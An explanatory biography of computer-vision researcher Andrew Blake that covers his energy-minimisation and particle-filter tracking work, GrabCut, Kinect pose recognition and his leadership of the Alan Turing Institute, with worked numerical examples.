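# Andrew Blake: a career in computer vision, from Cambridge mathematics to the Alan Turing Institute

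## Education and university research at Edinburgh and Oxford, to 1999

Professor Andrew Blake (born 1956) is a British computer scientist whose field is computer vision, the study of how a machine can work out what is in a scene from images. He did his university research at Edinburgh and Oxford, later directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, and became the first director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. A recurring question in his career is whether a machine should explain what it sees with a model or learn to recognise it from examples.

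A camera produces an array of numbers that does not mark where a cup ends and the table behind it begins. A sudden change in brightness may be the edge of an object, a crease in a surface, a change of paint or a shadow. Clutter makes the ambiguity worse, because a busy desk is full of edges, and many of them look like part of the hand a program is meant to find.

One way to choose among possible interpretations of an image is to score them. An energy function is a formula that gives each interpretation a number, lower for better ones, and the program searches for the lowest. Another way is to use probabilities. A prior is the probability of an interpretation before the program takes the image into account, and a posterior is its probability afterwards. Under Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of getting this image if the interpretation were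 true. A generative model supplies that last probability by simulating how a hypothesised scene would produce an image. Researchers train a discriminative model on examples to map features of the image directly to an answer such as "hand" or "no hand".

### From Ferranti to Michie's unit

Blake took a BA in Mathematics and Electrical Sciences at Trinity College, Cambridge, in 1977 and then spent a year at MIT as a Kennedy Scholar. Galanos (2024) interviewed him about the following years in April 2024, for a project on the history of AI at Edinburgh. The accounts of Ferranti, the unit he joined and why he left Edinburgh are his own recollections, some forty years after the events.

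Blake said he had never really intended to do research. He went to work for Ferranti, an electronics company, in Edinburgh, on a distance-measuring project with a military slant. The project then turned to cameras. The engineers measured a moving helicopter's speed by pointing a camera at the ground and using how the ground moved through the picture. Ferranti cancelled the work, and Blake decided that at a university he could at least choose his own subject without a boss running out of money halfway through.

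Blake worked in industry for two years according to the British Machine Vision Association's profile, *Andrew Blake*, but he said three in the interview. Two years fits the other dates better, since he left Cambridge in 1977, spent a year at MIT and arrived at the University of Edinburgh in 1980.

Blake's first choice had been University College London, where a Professor Duff was building a computer specially for processing images, but Duff had no place for him. In the library Blake came across the *Machine Intelligence* books of Donald Michie, who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the war and had started AI research at Edinburgh. By 1980 Michie was out of favour and ran only a small Machine Intelligence Research Unit, separate from the university's AI department. Michie himself worked on machine learning. Although his laboratory had no robot, he wanted somebody to work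 on vision because he felt a robotics laboratory ought to have such a person.

Blake got a salary and a subject that nobody around him knew. He told Galanos that he was "completely on [his] own to begin with". He also paid no fees for his PhD. Researchers of a certain grade could take one free of charge, but the grade itself required a PhD, and Michie successfully argued that Blake's time in industry was worth as much as one.

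Michie's interests also gave Blake an early introduction to learning from examples. For Michie's consultancy, Blake used ID3, an early learning program by the Australian researcher Ross Quinlan, to analyse the large amount of data that BP was collecting from its oil rigs. In his vision research, he specified a model himself instead of learning from examples. His thesis, *Parallel computation in low-level vision* (1984), for which he received his doctorate in 1983, is about turning a television picture into something like an artist's line drawing. He assumed that brightness varies smoothly almost everywhere and drew lines where it doesn't. He then applied the same idea along each line to find its corners. No known method could guarantee the best solution to the resulting optimisation problem in a reasonable time, so he used one that found good solutions efficiently.

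Blake had designed the method for a machine with many processors working at once, but he tested it on a software simulation of one. He recalled that a single image took an hour or more. "Nobody thought this was actually working", he said of computer vision in those days, meaning as a technology that anyone could use.

Blake found a copy of Geoffrey Hinton's doctoral thesis, *Relaxation and Its Role in Vision* (1977), on his desk at Edinburgh. Hinton, who later became famous for his work on neural networks, had left just before Blake arrived. Blake's next project used Hinton's idea of a weak constraint, a rule that a solution may occasionally break, but with a penalty.

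### The weak string

After his doctorate, Blake moved to Edinburgh's computer science department as a lecturer and used his first grant to hire a research assistant, Andrew Zisserman. Their book *Visual Reconstruction* (1987) deals with recovering a clean signal from noisy data without losing its sudden jumps. The usual method was to blur the data to remove noise and then look for the steepest places, but blurring also shifts the jumps by distances comparable to the blur's width.

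The simplest case in the book is a single row of measurements $d_0, d_1, \dots, d_N$. Picture an elastic string with height $u_i$ at position $i$. Springs pull each point of the string towards its measurement, the string resists stretching, and it may snap between any two neighbouring points. Its energy is

$$E=\sum_i (u_i-d_i)^2+\lambda^2\sum_{\text{unbroken links}}(u_i-u_{i-1})^2+\alpha\times(\text{number of breaks}).$$

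The first term keeps the string near the data and the second keeps it flat. The third adds a fixed penalty $\alpha$ for each break, so the string breaks only where a jump in the data would otherwise add more than $\alpha$ to the first two terms.

Suppose the data consist of one isolated step of height $h$. An unbroken string rises gradually from the lower level to the upper one, over a distance of about $\lambda$ on each side of the step. If one treats the string as continuous, its misfit to the data and its stretching each add a penalty of $\lambda h^2/4$, for a total of $\lambda h^2/2$. A broken string follows the data exactly and incurs only the penalty $\alpha$ for the break. The string therefore breaks when $\lambda h^2/2>\alpha$, or $h>\sqrt{2\alpha/\lambda}$. With $\lambda=4$ and $\alpha=8$, the threshold is 2. The string breaks at a step of height 3, because smoothing over it would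 incur a penalty of 18, compared with 8 for breaking. At a step of height 1, the smoothing penalty is only 2, so the string stays intact.

Calculations like this one give both parameters a meaning and also reveal the model's limits. Blake and Zisserman showed that two steps close together interfere with each other. With the same numbers, a bump one unit wide has to be about twice as tall as an isolated step before the string breaks at its sides. Slopes are a more serious problem, because a long ramp that climbs by more than 0.25 per unit of length can come out as a staircase, with jumps that are not in the data.

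Stuart and Donald Geman had shown in 1984 that minimising such an energy amounts to holding a particular prior, in which the probability of a signal is proportional to $e^{-E/T}$ for some constant $T$. Blake and Zisserman called this "something of a shock". They objected that the prior can assign a higher probability to a rough but level surface than to a smooth sloping one, and they preferred to think in terms of strings and springs. Blake evidently came to accept the probabilistic approach, because ten years later his best-known algorithm used priors and posteriors throughout.

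### Graduated non-convexity

The energy is easier to write down than to minimize. Each of the $N$ links may be whole or broken, which gives $2^N$ combinations. The explicit choice can be removed, because under the better option a link whose ends differ by $t$ adds the smaller of $\lambda^2t^2$ and $\alpha$ to the energy. Plotted against $t$, this amount forms a valley with a flat plateau on either side. In the example it rises as $16t^2$ until it reaches 8, at a difference of about 0.71, and stays there. The sum of many such curves has many local minima, and a program that only moves downhill will stop at the first one it reaches.

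Graduated non-convexity avoids this by starting with an easier landscape. The data term curves upwards everywhere, so the rest of the energy can curve downwards a little without creating extra hollows. The method replaces the sharp corner between valley and plateau with an arc that bends downwards gently enough for the data term to offset it. For the string, Blake and Zisserman calculated that the arc's downward curvature can be at most 1/2. The whole energy is then a single bowl, and any downhill path leads to the bottom.

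That bowl is a rough approximation of the real energy. With $\lambda=4$ and $\alpha=8$, the arc stretches from a difference of about 0.09 to 5.7, and links that fall in this range are neither clearly whole nor clearly broken. So the program doubles the curvature of the arc, which makes it shorter, and moves downhill again from where it stopped. It repeats this until the arc has shrunk almost to a point near 0.71 and the energy is almost the true one.

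The procedure gives exactly the right answer for an isolated step, but it can fail when two steps lie close together and both are near the threshold for breaking. Blake and Zisserman therefore concluded that there was no point in looking for a general proof that it works.

The main rival was simulated annealing, which escapes from hollows by chance. It accepts a change that raises the energy by $\Delta E$ with probability $e^{-\Delta E/T}$, and slowly lowers the "temperature" $T$ until it accepts almost no such changes. Given enough time, it finds the lowest point of any landscape, but this may take very long. The 1987 book put typical annealing runs at about 1,000 passes over the data, against as few as 50 for graduated non-convexity, but noted that the figures were hard to compare because they depend so much on the data and the energy.

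Blake (1989), in *Comparison of the efficiency of deterministic and stochastic algorithms for visual reconstruction*, then ran a cleaner test using the weak string, whose exact solution can be obtained, so he could check whether each algorithm's answer was correct. He concluded that graduated non-convexity outperformed simulated annealing. This is good evidence about the weak string, but Blake had built his method for that problem. Annealing works on almost any energy, so a method specialised for the weak string ought to beat it there.

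### The move to Oxford

Blake had left Edinburgh by the time the comparison came out. He had liked the computer science department, and a Royal Society fellowship had freed him from teaching, but the university had decided that vision belonged in the AI department. When the university held a competition for a new lectureship in computer vision, the AI department's bid came first and the computer scientists' came last. Blake told Galanos he took this as a sign that he would have no chance to expand his work there.

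In 1987 Blake became one of Michael Brady's first recruits to the robotics laboratory that Brady, a professor at MIT, was setting up at Oxford. Zisserman moved with Blake. According to the BMVA, Blake worked in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science until 1999, ran its Visual Dynamics Research Group and became a professor in 1996.

### Following an outline through clutter

The Oxford group worked on video, and much of its research used active contours, which are curves that a program fits to an object's edges and moves with them from frame to frame. A free curve is too flexible to follow reliably, so the researchers restricted it to a few kinds of change. The outline of a head might shift, stretch and shear, which takes six numbers to describe, while a hand with moving fingers took twelve. These numbers make up the object's state, and tracking means estimating that state in every frame.

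The standard tool was the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the last one and corrects the prediction with the camera's measurements. It expresses the result as a Gaussian, or bell curve, with one best guess and a spread around it. This works well against a plain background. In clutter, several edges may fit the outline about equally well, so the posterior should have several peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. If the filter settles on the edge of a bookcase, it keeps no record that the head was the other possibility.

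Condensation, short for "conditional density propagation", replaces the bell curve with a crowd of guesses. Isard and Blake (1998), in *CONDENSATION*, represented the posterior as a set of possible outlines, each with a weight. Michael Isard was Blake's colleague at Oxford. For every new frame the algorithm does three things:

1. It draws a new set of samples from the old one, choosing each with a probability equal to its weight. Good guesses may come up several times and poor ones may vanish.
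2. It moves each sample with a motion model. The predictable part of the motion is the same for identical copies, and a random part then separates them.
3. It compares each moved outline with the new image and gives it a weight according to the match.

Four samples are enough to show one round. Suppose a head is moving to the right and only its horizontal position is unknown. The old guesses are 10, 20, 30 and 40, with weights 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Four random draws give 20 twice, 30 once and 40 once, so the guess at 10 drops out. The motion model then adds 2 and a random jitter to each position. The new image shows the head near 23 and a similarly shaped lamp near 31.

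| Chosen sample | After the shift | After the jitter | Match with the image | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 23 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 22 | 21 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 32 | 31 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 40 | 42 | 43 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The new weights are the match scores divided by their sum, 2.0. The head and the lamp both remain possible, and later frames can provide evidence to distinguish them. The weighted average position is 26.4, where there is neither a head nor a lamp, so the average is a poor summary of what the tracker has found when there are several peaks. Isard and Blake pointed this out and wanted better ways to extract information from such a set of samples.

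To score an outline, the program searches along short lines at right angles to the curve for the nearest edge in the image. It adds up the squared distances, capping each one. The same capped curve governs a link of the weak string, and it has a similar effect here. A missing edge adds a fixed amount to the total, however far away the next edge is, so the program can keep a good guess while something briefly hides the object.

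Isard and Blake learned the motion model from examples. For a film of a dancing girl, they first tracked her head against a largely plain background using a Kalman filter with default settings, which followed it for 2.8 seconds. From that stretch they learned a rough model of how she moved. With the rough model, the filter tracked her for 16 seconds, long enough for them to learn the better model they used in Condensation. The tracker therefore combined a generative model with learning, but they learned only the motion model. They still designed the formula for comparing an outline with the image by hand, because they did not yet have a way to estimate it from data.

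They tried the tracker on four scenes. The most telling shows the dancer, now in front of a cluttered background, because they also ran a Kalman filter with the same motion model on it. The Kalman filter lost her head after about 0.8 seconds and never recovered. Condensation followed it for all 10 seconds with only 100 samples, though the researchers had to set the starting position by hand because so few samples could not cover the whole picture. At one point a computer screen drew the samples away, and the peak there was briefly higher than the one on the dancer. A tracker with a single peak would almost certainly have stayed with the screen. Condensation returned to her head within about 60 milliseconds.

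In a 2.8-second sequence of three people in a room, a tracker that they had built for one person followed all three with 1,000 samples, even while one walked in front of the others. The tracker also followed a hand flexing its fingers over a crowded desk for the full 10 seconds of video. The hand's state was described by twelve numbers, and they began with 1,500 samples and dropped to 500 within four video fields (half-frames, fifty to the second).

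In the last test, the program had to follow one leaf on a bush in the wind for 12 seconds, when any of the other leaves could be mistaken for it. It succeeded with 1,200 samples, at 6.5 updates a second on a 200 MHz desktop workstation. With 200 samples it reached the video rate of 25 updates a second, but the outline sometimes slipped. The motion model for the leaf came from the same 12 seconds of film, so this was a weaker test than the one with the dancer, although the researchers reported that the model also worked on other sequences without further training.

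Researchers still had to find by trial and error how many samples a new problem needed. Isard and Blake proved that the weighted samples approach the true posterior as their number grows, but the proof does not show how many are needed for a particular accuracy, or whether a long sequence needs more than a short one.

The sampling scheme was not new, as they acknowledged. Gordon, Salmond and Smith (1993), in *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation*, had already published a "bootstrap filter" with the same cycle of predicting, weighting and resampling. In one of their simulations, the task was to locate a moving target from compass bearings alone, and the filter homed in on the target while an extended Kalman filter drifted away. Cappé, Godsill and Moulines write that the field commonly regards the bootstrap filter as the first modern particle filter. Johansen (2024),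 in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*, a talk on the filter's history, pointed to close forerunners in a 1992 paper by Stewart and McCarty with essentially the same idea and in technical reports by Pierre Del Moral and co-authors from 1992 and 1993.

Isard and Blake contributed the parts specific to vision. They tracked outlines instead of points on a radar screen, compared them with the image using a score that tolerates clutter, and learned the motion from film. Most visual trackers today use deep neural networks trained on large collections of video, which learn the comparison with the image as well as the motion.

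## Microsoft Research Cambridge, 1999 to 2015

In 1999 Blake moved from Oxford to Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. According to DataSig, a British research programme in mathematics and data science, he joined as a senior researcher to found the Computer Vision group, was made a deputy managing director in 2008 and became director in 2010. He left in 2015 to run the Alan Turing Institute.

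Blake's work soon spread from tracking to editing images. His *Selected publications* include papers on pasting part of one photograph seamlessly into another (2003), correcting a caller's gaze in a video call (2003) and separating a person from the background in live video (2006).

### GrabCut

*GrabCut* (Rother, Kolmogorov and Blake, 2004), one of the editing projects, became part of Microsoft Office. It addressed segmentation, the division of an image into regions, in this case an object and its background. Photoshop's Magic Wand selected connected pixels of similar colour, so it struggled when the object and background shared colours. The Magnetic Lasso followed edges as the user traced the outline, but it often took the wrong path in textured areas. Yuri Boykov and Marie-Pierre Jolly had combined colour and edges in 2001, but their method required the user to mark parts of both the object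 and the background. *GrabCut* reduced the marking to a rectangle dragged loosely around the object.

The program takes a strip of pixels just outside the rectangle as definite background and provisionally labels everything inside as object. It then fits one colour model to each group. A model is a mixture of about five bell curves over red, green and blue values, so an object can have several colours. If $z_n$ is the colour of pixel $n$ and $\alpha_n$ its label, the energy is, slightly simplified,

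$$E=-\sum_n \log p(z_n\mid\alpha_n)+50\sum_{\substack{\text{neighbours } m,n\\ \text{with different labels}}}\frac{e^{-\beta\|z_m-z_n\|^2}}{\text{distance}(m,n)}.$$

The first sum is low when each pixel's colour is probable under the model for its label. The second adds a penalty for each pair of neighbouring pixels that the boundary separates, which favours compact regions with short boundaries. The exponential makes this penalty small where the colours change sharply. Rother and colleagues set $\beta$ from the average contrast of the image and chose the weight of 50 using 15 training images. For two pixels side by side, the penalty is 50 if their colours are identical, about 30 if the squared difference between their colours equals the image average, and about 0.3 if it is ten times the average.

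A single pixel labelled "object" in the middle of the background incurs a penalty at its boundary with each of its eight neighbours. At average contrast, these penalties add up to about 207. To offset them, the pixel's colour would have to be $e^{207}$ times as probable under the object model as under the background model, so such specks disappear.

As with the breaks in the weak string, $N$ pixels allow $2^N$ labellings, but this time an exact method can find the best one. It uses a network that links each pixel to its neighbours and to two terminals, "object" and "background". The links between neighbours are as strong as the penalty for giving them different labels, and the colour models set the strength of the links to the terminals. Cutting enough links to separate the terminals leaves every pixel attached to one of them, which gives its label. The total strength of the cut links equals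 the energy, apart from a constant, so the cut with the lowest total strength gives the best labelling. Standard algorithms can find that cut efficiently because each pixel has only two possible labels and the penalty for giving neighbours different labels is never negative.

The first cut relies on poor colour models, since the rectangle also contains some background. The program therefore refits both models to the new labels and cuts again, repeating this until the energy stops falling. It took 12 rounds on a photograph of a llama. No step can raise the energy, but the process may end in a local minimum, because each cut is the best one only for the current colour models. The user can correct mistakes with a few brush strokes. Finally, the program makes a narrow strip along the boundary partly transparent to deal with blurred edges.

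Rother and colleagues compared GrabCut with Boykov and Jolly's method on 20 images. GrabCut needed significantly less work from the user on 15 moderately difficult images and about the same on the rest. They also measured errors on 50 images for which the correct outlines were known. GrabCut, given one loop drawn around the object, had an error rate of 2.13%. The older method, given a second loop inside the object as well, had an error rate of 1.36%. They called the accuracy almost the same, though GrabCut's error rate was more than 50% higher. GrabCut took 0.9 seconds to process a rectangle of 450 by 300 pixels, which was fast enough for interactive use. It did worst where contrast at the boundary was low, where object and background shared colours, or where the rectangle contained background unlike anything outside it.

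In his Gibbs Lecture to American mathematicians in January 2014, Blake said that the background removal tool in all Microsoft Office applications since 2010 was based on these principles. He also pointed out that the colour model is crude, because it treats every pixel as an independent draw from a bag of colours. A picture simulated from it looks nothing like the original, but the model was good enough to separate a llama from a hillside.

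### Kinect

Tracking a whole human body in three dimensions was a much harder test for generative models. In November 2010 Microsoft launched Kinect, a camera that let people play Xbox games by moving their bodies. It measured the distance to the surface seen at each pixel, so the colour of clothes and the pattern of the wallpaper no longer mattered.

The Cambridge laboratory's part began on 11 September 2008 with an email from Mark Finocchio of the Xbox team to Jamie Shotton, a researcher who had arrived three months earlier. Fitzgibbon (2011), another member of the Cambridge team, reproduced the message in the talk *Blue Skies, Ground Truth*. Finocchio had noticed Shotton's work on recognising objects by their contours, on which Shotton had published with Blake and Roberto Cipolla in 2005.

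The Xbox team already had a tracker, and its demonstration video looked so good that Andrew Fitzgibbon wondered why the team needed help. The tracker used a jointed model of a human body. It predicted the player's next pose from the last one, calculated the depth image that the model would produce in that pose, and adjusted the joints to reduce the mismatch with the camera's image. This is a fully generative approach, which Blake also calls "analysis by synthesis".

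Shotton described the tracker's faults in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Alumnus Dr Jamie Shotton and the development of Kinect for Xbox 360*. Players had to stand with their arms out in a T before it could lock on. If they moved unpredictably, it lost them and they had to return to the T. It worked well only for people built like the programmer who had designed it. It also failed too often for games. Shotton remembered it failing every five or ten seconds, while Knies, in *Kinect Body Tracking Reaps Renown*, wrote that it sometimes failed after only about a minute.

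Fitzgibbon used arithmetic to show that improving the tracker would not be enough. If it had a 0.1% chance of losing the player in any one frame and could not recover, then at 30 frames a second its chance of lasting a minute would be $0.999^{1800}$, or about 16.5%. A tracker ten times as reliable would still have a 59% chance of failing within five minutes. The team therefore needed a method that could find the body in a single image, without knowing its previous position.

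Their first attempt compared the whole body with a large collection of example poses and chose the closest match. This gave rough poses, but it took half a second per frame, and the collection would have had to cover every combination of limb positions, body shapes and sizes. Fitzgibbon estimated that there were around $10^{13}$ possibilities.

Shotton then proposed labelling pixels by body part instead of matching whole bodies. He had already trained programs to label each pixel of a photograph as "cow", "grass" or "water", and the same method could be applied to body parts. Blake, his supervisor, opposed the idea, but about a month later Shotton showed him a prototype, and Blake was astonished at how well it worked. In 2015 Blake joked that "my pivotal contribution to this work" had been to tell Shotton it would never work (Linn, *Microsoft researcher Jamie Shotton receives MIT Tech Review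 young innovator honor*). He told the story again in a 2016 lecture, and The OR Society's summary, *Blackett 2016* (2016), described him as having "nailed his colours" to the generative approach.

### How the body-part classifier works

Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues published the design in *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images* (2011). It divides the body into 31 parts, such as the left hand and the right knee, and a discriminative model gives every pixel a probability of belonging to each part.

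To do this, the program puts each pixel through a series of yes-or-no questions about depth. Fitzgibbon and Shotton (2011), in *Computer Vision Advances*, gave an example, which asks whether a spot 30 cm up and to the left lies over 12 cm deeper than the one the pixel shows. If $d(x)$ is the depth at pixel $x$, a question compares

$$f(x)=d\!\left(x+\frac{u}{d(x)}\right)-d\!\left(x+\frac{v}{d(x)}\right)$$

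with a threshold, where $u$ and $v$ are two offsets. Dividing by the depth allows for the fact that distant people look smaller. An offset of 100 reaches 50 pixels across the image for somebody two metres away and 25 pixels for somebody at four metres, which is the same distance on the body.

Each answer determines the next question, so the questions form a decision tree. The researchers used three trees, each up to 20 questions deep, and averaged their results. During training, the computer tries many random questions at each point in the tree and keeps the one that most reduces uncertainty about the body part. If four head pixels and four hand pixels reach a point, the uncertainty is one bit. A question that separates the two groups removes all of it, while one that puts three head pixels and one hand pixel on one side, and the reverse on the other, removes only about 0.19 bits. Quinlan's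 ID3, which Blake had run on BP's oil-rig data in Edinburgh, chooses its questions in the same way.

Nobody could have labelled enough real images by hand, so the team recorded actors dancing, kicking, running and driving, picked out 100,000 distinct poses, and transferred them to 15 computer-graphics bodies of different shapes and sizes. The graphics software then produced depth images with every pixel labelled with the correct body part. In his Gibbs Lecture, Blake said that good performance had taken over a million labelled examples. The winning classifier still depended on a simulation of how bodies produce images, but the simulation ran beforehand to make the training data, and the Xbox did not have to search through it during a game.

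After labelling the pixels, the program looks for clusters that probably belong to the same body part and proposes a joint a few centimetres beneath the surface. It also uses the probabilities of the other labels, so it can place the joint correctly even when a pixel's most probable label is wrong.

Shotton and colleagues measured accuracy with mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards finding joints to within 10 cm and penalises false or duplicate proposals. The system scored 0.731 on 5,000 synthetic images and 0.914 on 8,808 real images of 15 people. The test on real images was easier because the poses varied less and the score covered only the head, shoulders, elbows and hands. When players could face in any direction, which makes left and right easy to confuse, the score on synthetic images was 0.655.

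A version of the system with a simpler way of finding clusters ran at 200 frames a second on the Xbox 360's graphics processor and scored 0.677 on the synthetic images. The version that scored 0.731 ran at about 50 frames a second on an eight-core desktop computer. Both were faster than the camera, which delivered 30 frames a second.

The finished product still used tracking. The Xbox engineers wrote another program that joined the proposals into a skeleton and used earlier frames to keep the skeleton's movements consistent. If the program lost the player, the classifier could find the body again in the next image.

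Blake's contribution to this work is harder to identify than his colleagues'. Shotton devised the algorithm that identifies body parts, Toby Sharp made it run fast on graphics hardware, and Mat Cook produced the training images. Fitzgibbon advised on all the components. Knies also credited Blake with a seminal contribution but did not say what it was. *Professor Andrew Blake wins award for Xbox Kinect* (Exeter College, Oxford, 2011) described him as the leader of the team of five. Finocchio, Richard Moore and Alex Kipman are also among the research paper's eight authors.

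Blake took part in the early discussions with Fitzgibbon and with Shotton, who later proved him wrong. According to Linn, Blake and Cipolla had earlier guided Shotton's doctorate and urged him to look into machine learning.

### Running the laboratory

The laboratory Blake took over had grown from three researchers in 1997 to more than 150 people, according to Digital Health's *Stay sharp* (2010). While still deputy managing director, he told The Register (2010) about plans to move the lab to a larger, better-equipped building beside Cambridge railway station.

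In *Microsoft Research Cambridge*, his review of 2011, Blake admitted that he had known some parts of the laboratory much better than others and was now getting to know the rest. About 100 people had arrived that year, including interns and visitors. Most of the review covers awards and research that had gone into products, such as new features for the programming languages C# and F# and software that recognises organs in medical scans. In Microsoft's *Inside Microsoft Research Cambridge* he went further, saying that the company's researchers had influenced virtually every product it shipped. He made this claim as a director describing his own organisation, but the examples in the 2011 review do show that the influence reached well beyond computer vision.

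By then he was himself arguing for learning from examples. In an interview for TechRadar's *Beyond Kinect*, he said that people had "got burnt" over many years trying to write down rules for what counts as a cup. He said this was far too hard and that the answer was to train the machine on examples. He also hoped to control his DVD player with gestures, such as a raised hand to stop the film, but did not know how reliably a machine could interpret them. OnMSFT, a Microsoft news site, reported that Chris Bishop succeeded him as director in September 2015.

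Blake received honours during his time in both universities and industry. His own short biography, *Professor Andrew Blake*, lists two prizes from the European Conference on Computer Vision, shared with Cipolla in 1992 and Isard in 1996. The Royal Academy of Engineering made him a Fellow in 1998 and gave him its Silver Medal in 2006. He shared the Marr Prize, a leading award in computer vision, with Kentaro Toyama in 2001, and received the Institution of Engineering and Technology's Mountbatten Medal in 2007. The Royal Society's *Professor Andrew Blake FREng FRS* records his election as a Fellow in 2005 and his service on its Council from December 2010 to November 2012. In June 2011 the five Cambridge researchers won the MacRobert Award, the Royal Academy of Engineering's top prize for innovation, and £50,000 for their work on Kinect. Clare Hall, his Cambridge college, also lists honorary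 doctorates from Sheffield and Edinburgh in 2013, the Lovelace Medal of the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, in 2017, and an honorary fellowship at Exeter College in 2024. The Kinect paper won the Longuet-Higgins Prize in 2021, according to Microsoft Research's *News & features*.

### The Gibbs Lecture

Blake gave the American Mathematical Society's Gibbs Lecture in Baltimore on 15 January 2014, under the title "Machines That See, Powered by Probability". The society has organised the lecture since 1923 to show the public what mathematics contributes to the modern world. Einstein gave it in 1934. Blake was the sixth British scientist invited to give it, and he told Knies (2014), in *Blake's Gibbs Lecture Focus*, that the list of earlier speakers had left him "pretty much dumbstruck".

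Blake opened with products that already used machine vision, such as Kinect and cameras that find faces, and then turned to why seeing is so hard for a machine. He showed a blurry photograph of a man who seemed to be on the telephone with a computer mouse in front of him. The sharp version showed that the telephone was a shoe and the mouse was a stapler. Blake argued that people form a hypothesis from the evidence they have and revise it when better evidence arrives. He said a seeing machine has to do the same and therefore needs probability, which he called "the calculus of uncertainty".

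Blake then turned an energy function into a posterior, using the step that had shocked him and Zisserman in the 1980s. The terms of the energy that do not involve the image become the prior, and the others become the probability of the image given the interpretation. Each can then be replaced with something learned from data. For instance, a standard statistical method can reduce a large set of hand outlines to about a dozen numbers that describe nearly all the variation in shape. Changing the first number opens and closes the fingers. A tracker with this prior searches only among shapes that resemble hands. By now his generative models included many parts learned from examples, as the motion model in Condensation had been.

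According to Blake, the Kinect tracker failed because the posterior usually has several peaks, and a program that adjusts the dummy step by step climbs the nearest one. That works while the player moves slowly, because the nearest peak is then always the right one. After a sudden jump, the nearest peak may be wrong, and the program has no way to leave it. Condensation had coped with several peaks by tracking many guesses at once. In Kinect, the classifier estimates the joints directly from the new image, which gives the dummy a fresh starting point from which the generative model can compute the precise pose.

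In Blake's view, the discriminative part made the system robust and the generative part made it precise, but engineers had merely "bolted" the two together. From this he predicted that the best future systems would combine the two approaches, and he hoped for a single method that handled probabilities consistently and was fast enough to use. Only a year earlier, in *Machines (that learn) to See*, Blake (2013) had left open whether intelligent systems would depend more on theories and models or on "largely amorphous networks" trained on ever more data.

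Kinect supports only part of his forecast. It showed that a generative tracker needed a learned classifier, but Blake did not compare the combination with a purely learned system given still more data. One result in the Kinect paper is some evidence against the forecast. On another group's test images, the single-frame classifier located joints more accurately than that group's tracker, which also used the skeleton's structure and earlier movements.

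## The Alan Turing Institute, 2015 to 2018

In October 2015 Blake left Microsoft to start up the Alan Turing Institute, a national institute whose subject was much wider than vision. George Osborne, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had promised £42 million for it in his March 2014 Budget. A year later, Computer Weekly reported, the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick and University College London agreed to found it as a joint venture with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of research. The institute began work in July 2015, headquartered in the British Library in London.

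The government's £42 million was for five years. Each university added £5 million, bringing the total to £67 million, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering safety, offered another £10 million for research. Ministers had named "big data" one of eight technologies that would drive British growth. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016) quoted a 2012 estimate that big data could add £216 billion to the economy by 2017, two-thirds of it from making existing businesses more efficient.

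In a statement published by the University of Cambridge, Blake called the plan "very compelling". It would bring mathematicians and computer scientists together to develop the new discipline of data science, in an independent institute with links to industry. In a 2016 profile by the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, he said the institute aimed to "break new boundaries in the design of algorithms for analysing data". Its mission also included attracting leading researchers from abroad and advising policy makers on the wider effects of algorithms.

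### People, programmes and partners

The institute first had to decide what to work on. It scheduled 17 workshops between September and December 2015 to map the state of the field, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Workshop series kick-starts operations of new UK Data Science Institute* (2015). The OR Society reported that about a year later the institute had more than 150 researchers and partnerships with Lloyd's Register, the intelligence agency GCHQ, the chip maker Intel and the bank HSBC.

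Alan Wilson, a mathematician and geographer who builds computer models of cities, was the institute's chief executive by early 2018, when he gave a talk at the University of Exeter called *Introducing The Alan Turing Institute*. He listed 145 Turing Fellows, 19 research fellows, 64 PhD students and 13 software engineers and data scientists. The Turing Fellows included academics with posts at the partner universities, such as Jon Crowcroft of Cambridge, so the figures are not a count of full-time staff.

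The Lloyd's Register money paid for a programme in "data-centric engineering". In one project, researchers built a digital twin of a 3D-printed steel bridge that was due to go over a canal in Amsterdam. A digital twin is a computer model of one particular object, which engineers update using measurements from that object. It has much in common with the generative models Blake had worked on, because it predicts what the measurements should be and engineers correct it when the actual measurements differ.

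GCHQ had agreed at the launch to work with the institute on methods of data analysis. The defence and security programme later funded a study by Wilson and Weisi Guo of Warwick on whether algorithms could predict where conflict would break out. They treated cities as a network and found that conflict tended to occur at places central to the network. In a project closer to Blake's own field, Intel engineers worked with Warwick's image analysts and clinicians to make computers better at recognising tumour cells.

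The programme was very broad. Wilson's list of eight "challenges" ranged from healthcare and safer engineering to the economy, government and the humanities, and in 2017 the institute added artificial intelligence to its remit. The institute's leaders conceded in its *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024) that the early work had been too diffuse, "sometimes siloed in independent programmes", and held back by short-term funding. They were arguing for a new strategy, so they had a reason to stress the contrast with the earlier work. EPSRC (2024) wrote that the panel it had asked to review the institute recognised excellent work since the start.

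### Director, then research director

Blake's title differs between biographies. Exeter College, Oxford, describes him as the inaugural director from 2015 to 2018 in *Professor Andrew Blake FRS FREng*. DataSig calls him the former research director and says he stepped down in March 2018 to concentrate on his research, particularly autonomous vehicles.

Blake appears to have been the institute's director and later its research director. The institute appointed him as director, and both Edinburgh and The OR Society still called him that in 2016. Edge calls him research director in a biography written after he had been chosen for the 2016 Lovelace Medal. Alan Wilson was the institute's chief executive from 2016 to 2018, according to Digital4Planning's *Professor Sir Alan Wilson FRS FBA FAcSS*. Most likely Wilson took over the general management and Blake kept the research, but none of these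 biographies gives a date or a reason for the change. The statistician Adrian Smith became the next institute director in autumn 2018.

### Black boxes and explanatory models

Blake gave two large public lectures in these years, both about the choice between models and examples. The first was the 2016 Blackett Memorial Lecture, "Machines that learn: big data or explanatory models?" He gave it to operational researchers, who use mathematical models to help organisations make decisions.

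Blake's first examples included the $1 million prize that Netflix offered in 2006 for help with recommending films, and the software that finds faces in a camera's view. The black box trained on masses of examples had worked best for finding faces. He also demonstrated Microsoft Office's background removal tool and retold the story of Kinect. He conceded that trained recognisers were powerful but named two weaknesses.

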